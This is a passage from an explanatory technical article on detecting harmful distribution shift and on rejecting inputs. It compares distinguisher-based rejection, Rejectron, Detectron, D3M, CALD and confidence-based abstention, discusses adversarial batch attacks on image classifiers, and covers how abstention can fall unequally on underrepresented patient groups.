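Calibration also doesn't protect ordinary uploads that the attacker has seen. The attacker can add near copies of them to the batch, which raises their scores but not the scores of the held-out images. The platform may then reject many more than 1% of these uploads. Cross-fitting doesn't prevent this, because a distinguisher that never trained on an upload has still trained on copies of it. The theorem for Rejectron does cover this case, since it holds even when the attacker sees every ordinary upload before choosing the batch.

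An attacker who can wait may also choose the order in which images arrive. In their later paper, Chen and colleagues tested this on DENT, a method that adjusts a predictor to each batch. When the attacker controlled the order, all seven predictors they tried did about 2 to 8 percentage points worse with DENT than without it. DENT is not a distinguisher, but a platform that retrains its distinguisher for every batch runs a similar risk, because images that would stand out as a group may go unnoticed if the attacker spreads them over many batches.

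Pooling several batches makes the attack harder. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025) studies a formal model in which the attacker sends a batch and the defender then answers. In this model, an attack that succeeds with a large batch also succeeds with any smaller one, because the attacker can send a random part of the large batch, so splitting a batch never rules out an attack that would have worked on the whole.

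## Why does it react to visible change and not to the predictor's mistakes?

A high distinguisher score means that an input looks unlike the training data, but a hospital deciding whether to trust an answer needs to know how likely the answer is to be wrong. Predictors tend to do badly on unfamiliar inputs, though they can also get unfamiliar inputs right and familiar ones wrong.

Let M be the set of inputs that the predictor gets wrong. Under covariate shift, M stays the same, so the predictor's error rate is P(M) on the source and Q(M) on the target. The shift changes the error rate by

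Q(M) − P(M),

and nothing that happens outside M affects this number. The distinguisher cannot tell which inputs belong to M, so it responds to differences between source and target wherever they occur.

### When every input looks new

Suppose the hospital buys a scanner that prints a small white mark in the corner of each image. The mix of patients stays the same and the mark doesn't affect the predictor's output, so its error rate remains 2.2%. But the distinguisher can identify the new scans by the mark alone. Every new scan gets an ideal score of 1, and the hospital rejects them all, although about 98% of the withheld answers would have been correct.

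Calibrating the threshold doesn't help, because it only limits the rejection of old scans, which have no mark. The marked scans are still rejected. By the standard of PQ learning, this result is perfect, because no source scan is rejected and no accepted target scan is misclassified. The brightened traffic signs that Chen and colleagues tested were also rejected.

Detectors that use only source data also have trouble with harmless changes. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) includes a "full-spectrum" test, in which a detector should reject new classes but keep familiar classes that appear in an unfamiliar style. The smallest drop in AUC among the detectors compared was from 72.85% to 66.17%.

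The hospital could test for this failure by adding the mark to its old, labeled scans and running the predictor on them. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general version of this test, which reproduces an observed shift on data with known labels. The method separates changes in the population from faults in the software that prepares the data, because both can produce the same shift. In experiments with simulated faults, this separation generally improved estimates of the predictor's current performance and of how much a repair would help.

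### When the labels change but the inputs do not

Now suppose the scans stay the same, but radiologists start to classify old scarring as abnormal instead of normal. The predictor's error rate on scans with old scarring rises from 2% to 98%. These scans make up 30% of the source, so the predictor's overall error rate rises from 2.2% to 31%.

The distinguisher can't detect a change in the labeling rule if source and target inputs have the same distribution, because every density ratio is then 1 and every ideal score is 0.5. A threshold calibrated to reject 1% of the source inputs rejects an arbitrary 1% of the target inputs and leaves nearly all the errors. Rejectron fails too, because its guarantee assumes that the true labeling rule stays the same. No method can do better with unlabeled inputs alone, since they would look the same if the rule had not changed.

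A few labels can reveal the predictor's mistakes, since the hospital would expect about 31 errors among 100 newly labeled scans instead of 2. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) develops tests that use labels to follow a predictor's error over time, and argues that alarms should separate harmful shifts from benign ones, whatever the kind of shift. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) has the same aim, and its method raises an alarm when the average error so far rises too far above its level on the source.

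*Failing Loudly* (2018) suggests labeling the inputs that the distinguisher most confidently assigns to the target, then checking the predictor's answers on them. If the predictor got only 2 of 100 marked scans wrong, the hospital could be fairly confident that the predictor's error rate on such scans was below about 7%, and could start using its answers again. If only the labeling rule had changed, the distinguisher would do no better than chance, so the selected scans would amount to a random sample, and labeling them would still reveal the errors. The method is only a heuristic, because good results on the highest-scoring inputs don't rule out errors elsewhere.

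### Rejecting only where plausible classifiers disagree

Rejectron uses the training labels to avoid some needless rejections, as in the blood marker example. Goldwasser and colleagues also draw an example with straight-line classifiers, where URejectron rejects a group of points that Rejectron keeps.

A group can be safe in this way if some positive training points lie between it and the negative ones. A line that labeled both the group and the negative training points negative would also label those positive points negative. Such a line does not fit the training labels, but URejectron cannot rule it out.

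This may not solve the scanner problem. Suppose the predictor labels a scan by a weighted sum of its pixels, and the corner pixel is always black (zero) in old scans. The weight on that pixel then has no effect on how well a classifier fits the training labels. A classifier with a large positive weight there labels every marked scan positive, and one with a large negative weight labels them all negative. The predictor disagrees with one of these two classifiers on every new scan, so Rejectron rejects all the new scans in two rounds, provided the predictor gives each label to more than a fraction ε of them.

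Rejectron keeps the marked scans only if the class contains no rules that depend on the mark. The hospital may know that the mark is irrelevant, but the training data doesn't show this.

### Detectron: testing whether a shift is harmful

In practice, the training procedure favors some rules over others, which can rule out many implausible ones. In *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) trained a small neural network on handwritten digits rotated by 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80 degrees. The network was almost equally accurate at every angle tested from −5 to 85 degrees. A distinguisher could flag a digit rotated by 85 degrees as new, even though the network classifies such digits accurately.

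Their method, Detectron, adapts Rejectron so that the disagreeing classifiers share the predictor's training procedure. It works as follows:

1. Copy the predictor and train the copy further. It should keep fitting the source labels but disagree with the predictor on a small sample of target inputs. Disagreeing on the whole target sample counts for less than fitting one more source input.
2. Stop if the copy's accuracy on held-out source data falls by more than 5 percentage points.
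3. Set aside the target inputs on which the copy disagrees, and train another copy on the rest. Use at most five copies.
4. Calculate the share of the target sample on which at least one copy disagrees with the predictor.
5. Do the same with 100 samples of fresh source inputs, and raise an alarm if the target's share is higher than in 95% of them.

A second version compares how uncertain the copies are, measured by the entropy of their average prediction.

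Ginsberg and colleagues compared Detectron with a test based on a domain classifier, another name for a distinguisher. This test trains the classifier on half of the target sample and checks whether it can tell source from target on the other half. The table shows how often each method detected a shift, with false alarms limited to 5%. All three shifts were harmful; for example, the predictor's accuracy fell from 87% to 77% on the photographs and from 93% to 81% on the tissue slides.

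| Shift | Target inputs | Domain classifier | Detectron, disagreement | Detectron, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New photographs (CIFAR-10.1) | 10 | 3% | 37% | 35% |
| | 50 | 4% | 83% | 92% |
| Tissue slides from another hospital | 10 | 11% | 97% | 97% |
| | 50 | 59% | 96% | 100% |
| Heart patients in other places | 10 | 15% | 24% | 45% |
| | 50 | 98% | 82% | 100% |

Detectron has a clear advantage with 10 inputs, but the domain classifier then has only five target inputs to learn from. On the heart data, the domain classifier had caught up by about 40 inputs, so Detectron's advantage may not apply to a hospital with thousands of new scans.

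The table contains no harmless shifts, so it also can't show whether Detectron ignores them. Ginsberg and colleagues define a shift as harmful if some classifiers that do well on the source disagree with one another more often on the target. By this definition, the scanner mark could count as harmful even if the predictor made no extra mistakes. Detectron can also miss real failures if the class of classifiers is too simple, and even small shifts count as harmful if the class is very rich.

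Detectron gives one verdict on the whole sample, so a hospital would learn that this month's scans are a problem but not which answers to withhold. On CIFAR-10.1, though, accuracy on the inputs that the copies didn't dispute rose as more copies were added, so the disputed inputs included a disproportionate share of the predictor's mistakes. But copies that train too long learn to disagree on nearly everything, and Detectron was compared with other methods only on whole samples.

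*On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) questions the loss that Detectron uses to produce disagreement and proposes a replacement that is equivalent to the original only when there are two classes.

### Do such tests stay silent when a shift is harmless?

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduces a successor, D3M, designed to raise an alarm only when performance drops. Instead of retraining copies, D3M draws many random variations of the predictor's output and records the largest share of inputs on which any single variation differs from the average prediction. It raises an alarm if this share is unusually high compared with the share on source data.

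D3M was tested on hospital records with a predictor of death within 14 days. A predictor trained on data from before 2018 performed almost as well in later years, and D3M raised few alarms. A predictor trained on patients aged 18 to 52 did much worse on samples with many patients of other ages, and D3M detected this, as did every other method tested.

On the three shifts in the table above, D3M's detection rates were broadly similar to those of Detectron's disagreement version, though they varied widely between runs on the heart data. The comparison probably favors D3M, because it was allowed a 10% false alarm rate, while the figures for the other methods match those Ginsberg and colleagues obtained at 5%.

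In November 2026, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues published a more demanding test in *When to Trust a PFN*. They collected 14 shifts and called seven harmless because accuracy fell by less than 4.8 percentage points, or rose. Their method, CALD, also trains a model to disagree with its own answers on the target, then measures how well it still fits a set of labeled source inputs. If the target resembles the source, the two goals conflict and the fit suffers, so an unusually good fit triggers an alarm. They tried CALD with two predictors for tabular data, TabICL and TabPFN.

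The table gives averages over the seven shifts of each kind, calculated from their results.

| Method | Silent on harmless shifts | Alarm on harmful shifts |
|---|---|---|
| CALD with TabICL | 57% | 95% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 47% | 77% |
| Predictor's confidence | 45% | 95% |
| Distribution of the predictor's outputs | 47% | 88% |
| Distribution of its internal features | 37% | 90% |
| Deep kernel two-sample test | 17% | 94% |
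| H-divergence | 9% | 89% |

The last two methods test for any difference between two samples and raise alarms for most harmless shifts. On one dataset, the shift improved accuracy by 9.4 points, yet 12 of the 15 methods compared with CALD raised an alarm every time, while CALD never raised one.

But CALD's average advantage over monitoring the predictor's confidence is modest, and CALD still raised an alarm for about half of the shifts counted as harmless. Some of these shifts lowered accuracy by more than 4 points, which a hospital might want to know about. Nguyen and colleagues also used known shifted data to choose CALD's learning rate for each dataset, although they report similar average performance with a fixed rate. They prove a version of the argument about M from the start of this section and conclude that no monitor based only on the distribution of features can track harm perfectly.

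### Comparing correct predictions with incorrect ones

For single inputs, a more direct approach is to compare correct predictions with incorrect ones instead of source with target. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, apply the Neyman–Pearson lemma to this choice. Let p_correct(x) be the density of inputs that the predictor gets right, and p_wrong(x) the density of those it gets wrong. Rejecting the inputs with the lowest ratio

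p_correct(x) / p_wrong(x)

catches as many mistakes as possible for a given share of correct answers withheld. By Bayes' rule, this gives the same order as ranking inputs by the probability that the prediction is correct.

In the original hospital example, both rankings put viral pneumonia first. But the new ratio puts bacterial pneumonia second instead of last, because the predictor gets it wrong more often than the other two familiar kinds.

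The ratio is hard to estimate without target labels. One of Heng and Soh's scores compares an input's distance to the nearest training examples that the predictor classified correctly with its distance to the nearest ones that the predictor misclassified. They combine this score with the gap between the predictor's two highest class scores.

These scores were tested on ImageNet photographs mixed with shifted versions, such as sketches and corrupted images. The table shows the error among accepted inputs, averaged over all possible acceptance rates. The photograph column also averages over ImageNet and six mixed test sets.

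| Ranking | Photographs | Shifted product reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from training examples | 9.8% | 21.3% |
| Highest class probability | 8.4% | 13.9% |
| Gap between the two highest scores | 5.7% | 14.1% |
| Correct against wrong, with the gap | 5.0% | 13.8% |

Ranking by distance from the training data, a measure of novelty, did worst on both. *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (2024) reports a similar pattern for medical images. Methods based on a network's features were better at spotting unusual inputs, but methods based on its confidence were better at spotting wrong predictions.

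Neither study tested a distinguisher trained on target inputs. Heng and Soh's scores also do not use the test batch, so they can miss repeated mistakes, as SelectiveNet did. The two approaches use different information, so a hospital might do better with both, but these experiments do not show how to combine them.

### Training the distinguisher on the predictor's features

The scanner mark would cause no trouble if the distinguisher could not detect it. One way to prevent detection is to train the distinguisher on the predictor's internal features instead of raw images. If those features don't encode the mark, the distinguisher can't tell marked scans from unmarked ones.

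However, the features may also leave out differences that matter. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to recognize airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Its training hadn't required it to distinguish cats from dogs, and its features for the two overlapped heavily. A detector based on distances between features had an AUC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. If a dog and a cat have identical features, the network gives both the same label, and a distinguisher that uses only those features can't reject the dog without also rejecting the cat.

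Li and colleagues also trained linear distinguishers on the features of four networks, using known examples of both ImageNet and new images. Even so, the distinguishers could not clearly separate the two on the harder datasets. A nonlinear distinguisher might do better, but it could not recover information that the features had lost. Ginsberg and colleagues likewise note that no shift test on a compressed representation is guaranteed to catch every shift.

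Learned features don't reliably hide harmless changes either. In the CALD experiments, the test on internal features flagged 63% of harmless shifts. Features therefore seem reasonable to use when the hospital knows of an irrelevant difference and can check that it doesn't affect them, but they can't replace a check on the predictor's answers.

### Who gets no answer?

Harmless shifts can also affect some people more than others. Suppose one group makes up 1% of the hospital's old patients and 10% of its new ones, while everything else stays the same and the predictor is equally accurate for everyone. The group's density ratio is 10, so with equal-sized samples its ideal score is 0.91. With a threshold of 0.9, the hospital rejects every scan from this group and none from anyone else, although its source rejection rate is only 1%.

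The problem arises when a group is much rarer in the source than in the target, as often happens when developers train a system on one population and sell it to another. Being rare in the training data is not enough, since a group that makes up 1% of both samples has a density ratio of 1.

Goldwasser and colleagues recognize that abstaining can spare underrepresented groups wrong answers. But it can also withhold correct ones, single out people who would rather stay anonymous, and give developers an excuse not to collect representative data. Their example is software that infers gender from photos of faces. A 2018 study by Buolamwini and Gebru found that commercial systems were highly inaccurate on dark-skinned faces, probably because of the systems' training data. In such cases, Goldwasser and colleagues advise against PQ learning and recommend collecting more diverse data, even if it costs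 more, or sometimes not using machine learning at all.

Ginsberg and colleagues observed something similar with Detectron. They trained a predictor on photographs of light-skinned celebrities, and Detectron quickly raised an alarm when given photographs of other celebrities. They warn that if such a test keeps a useful system out of one hospital, patients there may receive worse care than patients elsewhere.

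Most measurements of unequal abstention concern systems that reject inputs when their confidence is low. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found on five image and text datasets that such abstention can raise average accuracy while widening the gaps between groups, and can even lower accuracy for some groups. Suppose a predictor is right about 60 of 100 people in a group with moderate confidence and wrong about the other 40 with high confidence. Rejecting the 30 least confident answers removes only correct ones, so accuracy falls from 60% to 43%. For models trained to be similarly accurate across groups before any abstention, abstaining improved accuracy for every group.

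When the system abstains, the people affected may get worse decisions. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out that a human then has to decide without the system's help. Uncertainty is often concentrated in underrepresented groups, so abstaining can add to existing disparities.

*Classification with abstention but without disparities* (2021) describes how to set the rejection rate separately for each group. A hospital could do something similar with a distinguisher by comparing each new scan only with held-out scans from the same group. In the example, the group's new scans resemble its old ones, so the hospital would no longer reject them all. But only about 10 of the 999 held-out scans would come from this group, so the lowest nonzero rejection rate the hospital could aim for would be 1 in 11, or 9%.
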